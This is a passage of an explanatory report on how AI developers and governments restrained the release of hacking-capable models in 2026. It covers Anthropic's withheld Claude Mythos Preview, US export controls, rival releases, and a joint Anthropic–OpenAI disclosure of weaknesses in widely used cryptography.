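Competition between AI developers gives better models to defenders as well as attackers, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding software weaknesses with recent models. Ordinary people also use chatbots to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. This estimate doesn't measure harm, because victims can lose more money to one successful scam than a hundred correct warnings save.

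Attackers can benefit from AI faster than defenders. A defender has to find a weakness, write a fix and get every customer to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. Anthropic describes a Russian spying group that used AI to keep its tools ahead of security products, and says that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. But defenders can openly use a leading model's full capabilities if its developer trusts them.

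Delaying a release therefore may not improve safety. Suppose an open-weight model will reach a certain level of hacking ability in December. If a leading company releases a protected model of that level in June, defenders have six months to use it before then. If the company waits until September out of caution, defenders have only three months. The delay makes them less safe, unless the open-weight developer is relying on the leading company's model, in which case the open-weight release would also be delayed. A company can avoid this dilemma by giving defenders the model before releasing it more widely.

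### Who held models back

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too powerful (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Nobody had ordered the company to restrict the model, so this is the clearest example of a developer voluntarily limiting access because of hacking risks.

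Mythos led the rest of the market only briefly. By 30 April AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. This fits the argument that one company's caution achieves little when a rival is close behind. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so OpenAI hadn't simply given criminals what Anthropic was withholding. The release also gave a strong model to thousands of defenders who were not in Anthropic's programme.

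The government imposed that summer's limits. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

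Unlike a single company, a government can make rivals wait at the same time, but these measures only partly did. They treated two competitors differently and didn't bind Chinese developers. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Anthropic's models returned.

An open letter in August 2026 had more than 100 signatories, but it could restrain a developer only if a company or government chose to act on it. The White House Accord of September was also voluntary.

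In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

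Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance. Nobody has reported a crime that used these weaknesses, so the case is evidence about capability and restraint rather than cybercrime.

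It is hard to say how voluntary the restraint was. The companies decided to keep their methods secret and restrict access to the findings, even though publishing would have brought considerable prestige. But the *New York Times* had reported a few days earlier that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, so the companies appear to have withheld the results without agreeing to stop looking for more.

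Neither company's silence would have achieved much without the other's, and a third developer may reach the same result, perhaps one unwilling to consult the US government. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.
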